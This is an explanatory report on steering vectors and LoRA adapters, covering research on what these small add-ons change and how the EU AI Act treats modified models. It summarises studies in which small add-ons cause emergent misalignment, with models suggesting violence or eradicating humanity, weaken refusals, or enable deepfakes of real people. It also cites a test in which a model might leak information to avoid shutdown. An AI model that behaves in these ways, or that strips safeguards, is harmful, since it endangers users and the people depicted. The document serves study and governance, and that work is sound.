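# Rules for sharing small AI model add-ons: steering vectors, adapters and the limits of model release policy

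## What steering vectors and adapters are, and how they are shared

Steering vectors and adapters are small files that change how an existing AI model behaves. A steering vector is a list of numbers that software adds to a model's internal signals while the model runs. An adapter is a small set of extra trained parameters that works alongside the model's own. Both are add-ons that do nothing without a particular model, called their base model. People use them to give a chatbot a different tone, teach a model the vocabulary of a trade, make an image generator draw in one style, or change which requests a model will refuse.

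Add-ons cost little to make and travel separately from the base model, which complicates AI rules. The EU's AI Act, similar laws elsewhere and the safety policies of the large AI companies mostly cover whole models and the organisation that trained and released each one, the original developer. An add-on usually comes from someone else, perhaps a hobbyist, a university group or a firm's IT department. This downstream modifier may publish a file of a few megabytes that contains no model, and a stranger may then load it into a model that a third party supplied. Whether a rule applies to any of these people depends on technical facts: what the file contains, what it needs in order to run, whether anyone can remove it from the model, and who combines the two.

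### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the lists by large grids of numbers, called matrices, and sends the result to the next layer.

The entries of the matrices are the model's weights, also called parameters. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every user and every question. The lists that move through the layers are activations, which the computer calculates for each input and then discards. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download and run.

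Training a model means repeatedly showing it examples, measuring its error and adjusting its weights to reduce that error. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained model, with far fewer examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so it produces a new file as large as the original.

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to change a model's behavior: fine-tuning changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the model's intermediate activations. Adapters are a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. Steering vectors are used for steering, which grew out of interpretability research, where scientists altered activations to find out what they represented.

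### The two formulas

The commonest kind of adapter is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Hugging Face's *LoRA*, a documentation page from the company that runs the largest site for sharing models, describes it as a method that splits one large matrix into two smaller ones. Take a weight matrix W with n rows and m columns. A full fine-tune would add to it a correction with just as many entries. LoRA restricts the correction to a product of two thin matrices:

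W → W + BA

Here B has n rows and r columns, and A has r rows and m columns. The number r, called the rank, is much smaller than n or m. During training, W stays frozen and only A and B change, and the finished file stores only A and B. A reduces a list of thousands of numbers to r numbers, and B expands those into a full-length correction. This restriction reduces flexibility, but only slightly for many tasks.

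In practice the correction also includes a scaling factor s, and Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) write it as sBA in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*. They also describe how anyone with both pieces can compute sBA once and add it to W. This produces a merged model, a full copy of the base model with the change included in its weights.

A steering vector leaves W alone and acts on an activation h:

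h → h + αv

The vector v has the same number of entries as h, and α is a number that sets the strength. To make a vector for formal tone, a researcher might run the model on a set of formal texts and a set of casual ones, record the activations at one layer, average each set and subtract the casual average from the formal one. The difference points from "casual" towards "formal", and the software adds it at that layer as the model writes. Researchers train other steering vectors much as they train adapters.

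The boundary between the two kinds is less firm than the formulas suggest. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, trained adapters and steering vectors on the same body of about 18,000 synthetic documents, in order to make models more resistant to misuse. Their steering files hold more than a plain v. For each layer there is also a second list of weights, w, and a number b, which together decide from the activation itself how hard to push at each token:

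h → h + α · ReLU(w·h + b) · v

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. This kind of add-on reads one number from the activation and writes one direction back, much as a rank-1 adapter does. A legal test based on whether someone had "changed the weights" would treat two files differently even when their maker built them from the same data for the same purpose.

Two other details in that paper matter for deciding who is responsible for what an add-on does. Whoever runs the model can change the strength α from one conversation to the next, so the maker of the file does not fix how strongly it acts. Add-ons can also be combined. Subtracting one adapter of rank r from another gives a third adapter, of rank 2r, without further training, so a single small file can derive from two other adapters as well as a base model.

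### How large the files are

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. If its width is 8,192, each layer passes a list of 8,192 numbers for each token to the next layer.

One square matrix in the model has 8,192 × 8,192 entries, or about 67.1 million. A rank-16 adapter for that matrix has 8,192 × 16 numbers in each of A and B, or 262,144 in total. That is about 0.4% of the original matrix's size and takes up roughly half a megabyte. Models of this size commonly have about 80 layers, and an adapter for one such matrix in every layer has 21 million numbers and takes up 42 MB, or 0.03% of the full model. A steering vector for one layer has 8,192 numbers, takes up about 16 KB and would fit on about two dozen printed pages. Vectors for all 80 layers would take up 1.3 MB.

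*GRAFT* (2026) gathered 28 public text adapters for one 7-billion-parameter model. Their ranks ran from 8 to 128, and 16 was the most common, so it is a fair choice for the example. The adapters also differed in how much of the model they modified, from two kinds of matrix per layer to all seven. An adapter's size grows in proportion to both its rank and how much of the model it modifies, so one of rank 128 is eight times as large as one of rank 16 for the same matrices.

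Measured sizes fall in the same range. *Code2LoRA* (2026) describes an ordinary adapter, fitted to a single software project, that has 18.5 million parameters and takes up about 37 MB. An image-model adapter in *Adapters as Data* (2026) has 199,296 numbers, or about 0.4 MB at two bytes each.

Add-ons are smaller than full models and also take less effort to make. In a conference talk on model licensing, Duan, Du and colleagues (2025) compare pretraining a large model, which takes around 10^25 arithmetic operations and several months on thousands of chips, with LoRA training of 0.1% to 1% of the parameters on a single chip. According to Liu and colleagues, a few dozen examples can be enough for some tasks. So neither money nor equipment limits how many people can make an add-on.

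### Add-ons, prompts and full models compared

Four features separate these files in ways that later matter to copyright, licensing, product safety and AI-specific law.

| | Contains any of the base model? | Works alone? | Can someone remove it? | Who loads it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | No | No | Yes, by deleting the text | Any user, even of a closed service |
| Steering vector | No weights | No | Yes, by switching it off | Whoever controls the running model |
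| Adapter | Normally none | No | Yes, by unloading the file | Whoever controls the running model |
| Full fine-tune | Yes, in altered form | Yes | No, only by going back to the original | Whoever runs it, as a model in its own right |
| Merged model | Yes, mostly or wholly | Yes | Only with the adapter or the original at hand | Whoever runs it, perhaps unaware of the add-on |

A and B are new numbers and contain no entries of W. The adapter's row includes the word "normally" because common adapter software can also save whole retrained layers alongside these thin matrices, and those layers begin as copies of the base model's. Many steering vectors are averages of the base model's activations, so they are measurements of the model and don't reproduce any part of it. Whether such measurements count as "derived" from the model depends on its licence.

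The second column is the firmest of the four. An adapter's matrices must match the shape of the base model's, and its values are meaningful only in combination with the weights it was trained on. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) searched a public hub for adapters to two families of base model and took 40 at random from each. Only 6 of the 80 passed as usable with the base model the audit specified, and among those that loaded at all, the most common fault was that the adapter belonged to a different base. Many of the rejects presumably work with their own base models (an adapter for version 0.2 of a model suits people who run version 0.2), so the figure reflects confusion about which file goes with which model more than bad workmanship.

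However, an add-on is tied to a family of closely related models, not necessarily to one exact file. Lowet and Kurzeja trained most of their add-ons on the raw version of a model, before its developer had taught it to follow instructions. The add-ons still worked when moved to the finished version without further training. One add-on may therefore fit several releases by the same developer, including some that the add-on's maker never tried.

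Technical writers differ on whether a LoRA adapter changes a model permanently. Ostermann and colleagues classify LoRA as reversible because removing the file restores the base model exactly. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) sorts 48 ways of modifying a trained model by how long the change lasts, among other criteria, and lists LoRA as permanent but also modular. Both descriptions are partly right. A bank that puts an adapter behind its customer chatbot has changed its service until further notice, even though an engineer could unload the file in seconds. Lawmakers who write rules for lasting modifications will have to specify whether "lasting" refers to the file or the service.

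Anyone who still has the adapter can undo a merge by subtracting it from the merged weights, apart from rounding errors, and anyone who has the original model can go back to it. Someone who receives only the merged file can do neither, and may not know that it includes an adapter.

Anyone can type a prompt into the chat box of a closed commercial model, but loading an add-on requires control over the machine that runs the model. IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* describes vLLM-Hook, a plugin that lets developers inspect and steer a model's internal operations. The plugin works only on open-weight models because it needs this control. Most uses of a public add-on therefore depend on the original developer deciding to publish the model's weights and the user deciding to combine them with the add-on. The add-on's maker takes part in neither decision, and the altered behaviour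 first occurs on the user's machine.

### How add-ons travel

Most public adapters are on model hubs, and the main hub is Hugging Face. Hugging Face (2026) reported that it had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025, and that users were increasingly publishing adapters and other derived files. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) found 2,942,466 public model records in a more recent snapshot. Users created 1,145,805 of them in 2025, compared with 100,576 in 2022. Each record is a repository, which may hold a 140 GB model or a 40 MB adapter, so model counts like these include both.

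Liu and colleagues refer to hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters on the site, each trained on top of a particular base model. Two other sources support that order of magnitude.

The first is Hugging Face's *hf derivatives monthly*, a table that groups derived models by the maker of the base model. It lists 94,320 adapters for Alibaba's Qwen models, 38,865 for Google's models, 37,779 for those of the image-model company Black Forest Labs, and 13,225 under Meta's main entry. The next four entries bring the total to about 194,000, which is a minimum because the table has more entries.

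The number of adapters on Hugging Face can also be estimated from their share of the dependencies between models. Duan and colleagues found that adapters made up 33% of these dependencies, fine-tunes 50% and compressed copies (quantizations) 10%. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, extracted 1,033,781 such links from a snapshot of October 2025. Applying the 33% share to that total gives about 340,000 adapters. This is a rough estimate because the two studies counted at different times and by different methods, and it leaves out adapters whose makers never named a base model.

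Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's report on open models, gives a total of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models, with 180 to 210 new ones a day through the first seven months of 2026. These figures cover all kinds of derivatives. If adapters keep the 70% share they have in Hugging Face's own table, 125 to 150 of the new derivatives each day are adapters. Steering vectors are harder to count because the table has no column for them. Its categories are quantized, fine-tuned, adapter, merged and other.

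Adapters account for 97% of the derivatives of Black Forest Labs' image models, compared with a third of the derivatives of Meta's models. Image models also have dedicated sites, such as Civitai, where hobbyists post adapters for a style, a character or a face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) describes a growing layer of intermediaries between the developers of base models and end users, including organisations that build "artistic adapters". For liability purposes, Hugging Face and Civitai are both hosts because they store add-ons and offer them to others. Their upload rules are discussed with the law on platforms.

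A downloaded add-on needs software to attach it to a model, and for adapters that software is free and mature. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) lists PEFT, Hugging Face's library for making and loading adapters; diffusers, for image models; and vLLM and SGLang, which serve models to many users at once. With PEFT, switching on LoRA takes two additional commands. These are general tools that work the same way whatever a particular adapter does.

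Some adapters never reach a hub, because a company trains or runs them on its own machines and the customer sees only the output. For example, Tinker, a service from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, lets customers fine-tune open-weight models with LoRA without handling the hardware. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) analyses 24 days of records from Alibaba's commercial image service, which runs adapters for its customers, and finds 874 different adapters in use. Of 68,195 processing records, 22.3% involved at least one adapter and 1.6% involved several, up to six at once. When adapters from different makers shape the same picture, it may be hard to trace a fault to any one of them.

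Adapters can also be generated on demand instead of being shared as files. The system in *Code2LoRA* creates an adapter from about 8 KB of stored data on a software project and does not need to keep it after use. A rule that applies only when someone publishes a file would not cover an adapter used this way.

### Six test files

Legal concepts such as "new model" or "derivative" are easier to judge against fixed cases. The six files below cover most of the range, and all come from downstream modifiers. File C concerns an image model, and the other five concern the 70-billion-parameter model described above, which is assumed here to be open-weight. Files D, E and F make the same altered model available to strangers in three very different forms.

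- File A is a steering vector for tone. It holds 8,192 numbers for one layer, makes the model's answers warmer and less formal, and sits on a public hub for anyone to use.
- File B is an adapter trained on a firm's contracts. The firm made it so that the model would draft in the house style, and runs it on a server for its own staff. It has never published the file, whose training data include confidential text.
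- File C is an adapter that reproduces one real person's likeness. Its maker trained it on photographs of that person without asking, and posted it on an image-model site. With it loaded, the base model can place the person in any scene a user describes.
- File D is an add-on that weakens a model's safety training, the part of training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. Treat it as an adapter of about 40 MB on a public hub, though a steering vector could serve the same purpose. How well such files work is a matter for the evidence in the next section.
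- File E is D merged into a full model. It takes up 140 GB, runs without any other download, and appears on the hub as a model with its own name.
- File F is the data and script from which someone could make D. It consists of training examples and a short program, all of it plain text. It contains no weights and no activations, and no model can load it, but a person with the base model and a rented chip could run the script and end up with D.

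## What small add-ons can change: the evidence

An add-on's size and training cost do not reliably predict its effect. Researchers have used adapters of a few dozen kilobytes to make models give harmful advice on subjects that the adapters' training data did not cover. Hobbyists have published tens of thousands of adapters that reproduce real people's likenesses, some made from only 20 images. Equally small add-ons have also made models harder to misuse.

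### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that results from training a model on a narrow set of bad examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that gave the effect its name. Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity.

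Turner and colleagues produced the effect in 2025 with a single adapter of rank 1, the lowest rank possible. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated this on a 14-billion-parameter model trained on risky financial advice. They asked the model eight harmless questions, sampled 50 answers to each, and had another model score every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a threshold that excluded gibberish. The misalignment rate rose sharply once training on the bad advice began. In the 70-billion-parameter model of the test files, a rank-1 adapter for one square matrix would hold 16,384 numbers in 33 KB, twice the size of file A.

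An adapter's location in a model can matter more than its size. In *Emergent misalignment on a budget*, Pepe and Tipirneni (2025) took a 32-billion-parameter coding model with 64 layers and trained adapters on insecure code for four of the layers, one at a time. The training data were the same each time, but the effect was strong at two of the layers, moderate at one and almost absent at the other.

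Training an adapter takes little time and computation. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), training each adapter that caused misalignment took roughly 20 to 75 minutes on one data-centre chip. A chip of that class performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the usual precision, so even the longest run used fewer than 5 × 10^18 operations. Pretraining a large model takes roughly 10^25, more than a million times as many.

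The altered models behave normally most of the time. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. Each model answered 168 questions from outside its training subject, eight times each. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that the damage varies from question to question, and that they could predict where it would appear from the original model's activations, before any narrow training. Someone who tries a downloaded adapter on a handful of questions could easily miss the problem.

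Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate can also differ widely in which behaviours have become worse. Domingues and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery of the user, using 3,202 test items in all. For 12 of the 13 datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. These controls showed almost no misalignment, so the bad answers, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the effect.

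Researchers still dispute how robust the effect is. Rao and colleagues trained a model alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, about 40 good examples seemed both to reverse the misalignment and to protect the model against further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers evened out the lengths, retraining on bad advice made the model misaligned again. They reproduced emergent misalignment but concluded that existing demonstrations may overstate how robust it is. Claims that a few good examples have repaired a model deserve the same suspicion.

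Rao and colleagues also ran a standard test of harmful requests, which their model handled much as before, even though it misbehaved on innocent questions. Emergent misalignment is therefore a different fault from the loss of refusals that file D causes.

Such small files may suffice because the base model already contains the bad behaviour and the add-on only brings it out. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this. The researchers identified a small set of directions in a model's activations and blocked them during narrow fine-tuning, which reduced the misalignment rate from 27.7% to 0.0%. Blocking random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the identified directions to the model without fine-tuning produced misalignment, and higher strengths produced more of it.

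### Steering vectors: strong effects, weak control

Steering vectors can cause similar changes. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Dunefsky (2025) fitted a vector to a single example of harmful code. Applying the vector to the model made it more likely to give harmful answers to unrelated, open-ended questions.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compares steering directly with fine-tuning, using Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and two sets of harmful requests, one of 313 and one of 300. The original model gave no coherent harmful answers to either set. After fine-tuning on insecure code, it gave them in 19.8% of cases for the first set and 28.7% for the second. A steering vector derived from that fine-tuning produced slightly higher rates, 23.3% and 35.3%.

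Cao and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, but their tests measure compliance with harmful requests, which is closer to what file D does. Their fine-tuning result also differs from that of Rao and colleagues, who saw little change on the same kind of test. The two groups used different models and training data, and it is unclear which difference matters.

Steering is also hard to control. Cao and colleagues found that it had little effect at low strength, but that harmful answers increased rapidly past a certain point. A maker could therefore test a vector at low strength, find nothing wrong, and publish it for people who will use it at a higher strength. The effect also varied with the model's family and size and with the layer steered.

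Side effects increase with strength too. Pepe and Tipirneni derived steering vectors from their single-layer adapters and had to multiply the vectors by 20 to 150 to get comparable misalignment. At those strengths, the model was less coherent than with the adapter. Lowet and Kurzeja summarise earlier research as showing that fixed vectors work on some inputs and fail on others, damage unrelated abilities, and often do no better than a well-written prompt.

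Ostermann and colleagues assess steering more favorably. They rate it as precise and easy to reverse, with mixed evidence on how well several vectors combine and how easy the method is to use. The two assessments are partly compatible, since a vector can have the intended effect under the conditions its maker tested but not under others.

File A's harmless purpose is therefore some reassurance, but its small size (16 KB) is not, because a vector of the same length could make the model comply with dangerous requests. Likewise, files B and D are both adapters and could be exactly the same size. A rule that exempted small files would exempt all of them.

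### Adapters that depict real people

File C has tens of thousands of real counterparts. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched Civitai for every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" and found 34,439. Of these, 27,549 (80%) were also tagged as LoRA adapters. Users had downloaded the 34,439 models a total of 14.9 million times since November 2022.

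The researchers hand-labelled 15,349 variants of two families of image model on Civitai and Hugging Face to find out whom they depict. About 2,080 were designed to depict identifiable people, 96% of them women. Among the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models, 97 depicted a woman and one a man. Not everyone depicted was famous, and one person had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

Many model descriptions mentioned training on as few as 20 images, and one video tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, which a home computer can have. For ethical reasons the researchers did not generate any images with the models, so the study shows how available the adapters were but not how good a likeness each one produced. Download counts also don't show how people used the adapters. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", but this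 probably understates sexual use, because Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, so uploaders had reason to be discreet.

The researchers amended their press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), to welcome Civitai's announcement that it would remove all models of identifiable people. The law on such tools has also changed, and this report discusses it alongside the duties of hosts.

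### Specialisation, research and safety

Most add-ons have ordinary uses. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that the companies that build large models lack the capacity and sector knowledge to adapt them to every trade. The firm in File B, for example, knows how its own contracts should read, and an adapter lets it teach this to a model without giving confidential text to anyone else.

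Research also depends on add-ons. Scientists can use them to produce a fault on purpose and study it with few resources, and published materials let others check the result. Rao and colleagues could test the 2025 findings on rank-1 adapters because Turner and colleagues had released their training data and set-up. That release resembled file F more than file D, and it led to the discovery that answer length had distorted the apparent cure.

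Security work sometimes needs models that their users can alter. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Hugging Face turned to open-weight models to investigate a break-in to its servers by AI agents from OpenAI. Safeguards on leading closed models had wrongly flagged the investigation as an attack and blocked it. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter in July 2026 that made a similar case for open weights generally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed one of the letter's claims and thought it at least as likely that open weights make safeguards harder to develop.

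The best evidence that add-ons can make a model safer comes from Lowet and Kurzeja. They trained one set of add-ons on synthetic advice and stories that illustrate the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and a second set on a handbook that covers careful work but not ethics. Subtracting the second set from the first left what they call a constitutional adapter. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the LoRA version has about 426,000 parameters, or about 0.01% of the model's total, and would take up less than 1 MB.

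The add-ons made the model more resistant to attempts to trick it into answering harmful requests, although the training data contained no such requests or attempts. Against attacks that unfold over several messages, add-ons trained on the constitution alone raised the rate of successful defence by about 15 percentage points, and the subtracted versions raised it by about 30. Written safety instructions worked about as well against simple attacks but lost their effect when a long text separated them from the attack. The add-ons, which act on every token, kept working. In a separate test, the model had simulated access to email and a chance to leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid a shutdown. With the add-ons, it almost never leaked the information.

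The protection also made the model refuse harmless requests more often, by 10 to 18 points, and made it worse at coding and using software tools, though general knowledge and mathematics hardly suffered. Results for three other model families, none larger than 8 billion parameters, were somewhat weaker and more variable. Lowet and Kurzeja designed the method for companies that run a model for their customers and can keep the add-on switched on. It offers no protection against a person who downloads the base model and leaves the add-on out.

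Steering can also partly reverse the effects of harmful training. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning on risky financial advice raised a 70-billion-parameter model's misalignment rate from zero to 40.7%. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the rate to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the technique.

In the Lowet and Kurzeja study, add-ons trained only on the handbook about careful work made the model easier to trick, which should worry makers of ordinary add-ons. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier research in which harmless training data weakened refusals, even with LoRA. The harmless controls in their own study did not become misaligned, so file B probably would not make the firm's model malicious, but the model might agree to things it used to refuse. Nobody at the firm would have intended this, and a test of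 the model's contract drafting would not reveal it.

### The marginal-risk argument

Opponents of restrictions on files like D can argue from marginal risk, the harm that sharing a file adds to what would happen anyway. The argument runs as follows:

1. The base model supplies the dangerous capability, and D only removes the model's reluctance to use it.
2. Anyone able to use D could make it.
3. People who could make D would do so if nobody shared it.
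4. Sharing D therefore adds little harm.

The third premise is easy to leave out, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

The first premise is well supported for D. The experiments on blocked directions suggest that tiny changes bring out behaviour the model already has. But Williams and colleagues distinguish modifications that compromise a model's safety features from those that improve its capabilities, and a 40 MB adapter is large enough to do both. The premise fails for file C whenever the base model was not trained on images of the person. An image model may already be able to depict a film star, but the face of someone with a few thousand followers has to come from the adapter.

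The second premise has become more plausible, because people can now remove the safeguards of open-weight models quickly and cheaply. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) describes May 2026 tests in which Financial Times journalists found this. But making an add-on, unlike loading one, requires collecting examples, choosing settings and judging whether the result works, and the steering studies show how much can depend on one setting.

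Some people would rather pay than do this themselves. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 requests from Civitai's "bounty" system, where users can offer a reward for something they lack the time or skill to make. Of these, they identified 323 as requests for deepfakes of real people, including 289 for deepfakes of women. This counts against the second premise, because at least some of these users could not have made the file. It also partly supports the other side, because a person who finds no free file may be able to commission one.

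The third premise is the weakest. Only 2,804 users uploaded the "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues counted, and one of them uploaded 975. The models were downloaded about 5,300 times per uploader. Altered language models show a similar pattern. The maker of one tool for removing safeguards told the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times, or about 3,700 times each. Some of these downloads are repeats, and some come from researchers or people who are just curious. We can't tell from these figures how many downloaders would otherwise have made their own file. But far more people download these files than make them, so the burden of proof should lie with whoever claims that the downloaders would have made their own.

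Convenience matters most for harms that take little skill and happen often. Ten minutes of extra work would probably not stop someone capable of building a biological weapon with a model's help, but it might stop someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate, and there are far more people of the second kind.

The argument also leads to different conclusions about a single file and about a rule for all such files. If thousands of similar files are already online, deleting D changes almost nothing, and every maker can truthfully say the same about their own file. A legislator considering a rule has to compare the present situation with one in which all the files are harder to find, which means counting their downloads together.

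Files D, E and F differ in marginal risk even though all three lead to the same altered model. Users of File F have to build that model themselves, so the file mostly helps people who were already close to being able to do it. File D requires someone to find the right base model and load the file with it. File E runs as it is, so it is the most useful of the three to people who could not have made any of them.

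## When a modification makes a new model under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts special duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which are models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A provider is whoever places the model on the market, but a person who modifies someone else's model can also become one. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, expects this to happen only when the modification takes more than a third as much computation as the original training. That threshold is several hundred thousand times the computation needed to train an ordinary adapter, however much the adapter changes the model's behaviour.

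### Two recitals and a set of guidelines

The articles of the Act do not settle when a modified general-purpose model counts as a new one. Two recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law, touch on the question. Recital 97 mentions that people may modify or fine-tune models "into new models". Under Recital 109, a provider's duties after a modification cover only that modification.

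In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a law-journal article that appeared online in December 2025, Hacker and Holweg point out that recital 109 could mean either that an original developer who fine-tunes its own model has only limited extra duties, or that anyone who fine-tunes a model may become a provider. They prefer the second reading because the first leaves a gap. Under the first reading, an organisation could fine-tune a powerful model on hate speech without the original developer's knowledge. The organisation would have no duties, and nobody would have to assess the result.

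The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also extend the duties, though rarely, to downstream modifiers, who change another provider's model. A modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission's indicative criterion for a significant change is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

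Many developers do not publish their training compute. A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the figure uses a substitute threshold of a third of 10^25 operations if the original model has systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 if it does not. The Commission's indicative cutoff for a general-purpose model is 10^23 operations, so the substitute is normally the lowest value the true threshold could have.

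These guidelines date from 18 July 2025 and appear to be the current version. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives two later dates for guidelines on the same subject, 18 July 2026 and 28 April 2026. Both are probably errors, because the contents it describes, including the 10^23 threshold and the exemption for open-source models, match the 2025 text. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

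A modifier who becomes a provider has limited duties. They must document the modification for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy for the data they used and publish a summary of that data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. Some of these duties do not apply to models under an open-source licence. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

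The threshold applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies the model. *EU Commission* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Orrick, explains that anything the original provider does to its own model after the main training run begins, including fine-tuning, belongs to the same model. If the developer of the base model published file D, its existing duties as a provider would cover the file, whereas an outsider who published it would have no existing duties. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's own service, it can be unclear which of them is the modifier. The Commission regards control over the weights as an important factor, which suggests that the developer is the modifier.

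### The compute line in numbers

For a large language model, the European Commission accepts this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Suppose that the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model in the test files trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

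One third of this is 2.1 × 10^24 operations. Training an adapter for the same model on 10 million tokens (the text of roughly 80 novels) takes about 4.2 × 10^18 operations, 500,000 times less than the threshold. The formula somewhat overstates the adapter's compute, because LoRA training skips the updates to the frozen weights. Even the adapters described earlier that caused emergent misalignment took about this much computation or less.

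The number of parameters is the same in both calculations and cancels out, so in practice the rule compares amounts of training text. The adapter's maker would need to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat small and large models equally, but developers now train some small models on very large amounts of text. The Commission's annex lists a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. Anyone modifying that model would need 12 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, more than twice as many as for the far larger model in the example.

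Steering vectors fall even further below the threshold. Making one by averaging activations only requires running the model forwards, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. For 10,000 tokens, this comes to 1.4 × 10^15 operations, about 1.5 billion times less than the threshold. In law, the compute could even count as zero, because for models without systemic risk the Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to updating parameters, and making a steering vector this way updates none.

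For image models like the one behind file C, makers can also estimate training operations by multiplying the number of chips by the training time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed in use. In the Commission's annex, an image model with a billion parameters took 200,000 chip-hours, or about 10^23 operations, so the line, a third of that, is about 3.3 × 10^22. Suppose file C's maker trained it for 15 minutes on one home graphics card with a peak speed of 10^14 operations a second, half of it in use. That would take 4.5 × 10^16 operations, more than 700,000 times below the line.

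If the maker of the text adapter knew nothing about the base model's training, the substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 would apply, and the adapter would still be about 8,000 times below it. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and calls it primarily forward-looking. The modifications that could meet it are closer to what large laboratories do to their own models. Hacker and Holweg mention that training after the main run may have made up 40% of the total compute for OpenAI's o1.

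### Whether an add-on is a model on the market

Even a much lower compute threshold might not cover add-ons, because the Act gives these duties to whoever places a general-purpose AI model on the market. An adapter cannot perform any task on its own, so it is arguably not a general-purpose model. Users assemble the modified model on their own machines, usually for their own use, and do not supply it to anyone. On this reading, neither the maker of file D nor its users place a modified model on the market.

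One could also argue that D's maker supplies the modified model in two parts, one of which is already public, because anyone can download D and its base model and combine them with free software. The European Commission counts a first upload to a public hub as placing a model on the market, and treats the uploader, not the hub, as the provider. If the two-part argument fails, the maker of file E can avoid the rules by publishing the adapter unmerged, as D's maker does.

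But the argument also has awkward results, because the maker of an adapter that fits several releases of a base model could become the provider of several modified models at once. They would also be responsible for how other people combined add-ons and how strongly they applied them. The narrower reading fits the Act's definitions better, and legislators who want to cover add-ons should name them explicitly.

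The Act also counts a supply only if it is made in the course of a commercial activity, though the file can be free. A hobbyist who posts file D or E and earns nothing from it may therefore be outside the rules. Someone who made the file for a reward on a site such as Civitai would find this harder to argue.

A model can also legally count as being on the market without leaving a company. The Commission gives the example of a general-purpose model used for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. File B would fit this description if the firm drafted contracts for clients. There may thus be a stronger case for treating the private file B as part of a model on the market than the public file D.

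### How much room "indicative" leaves

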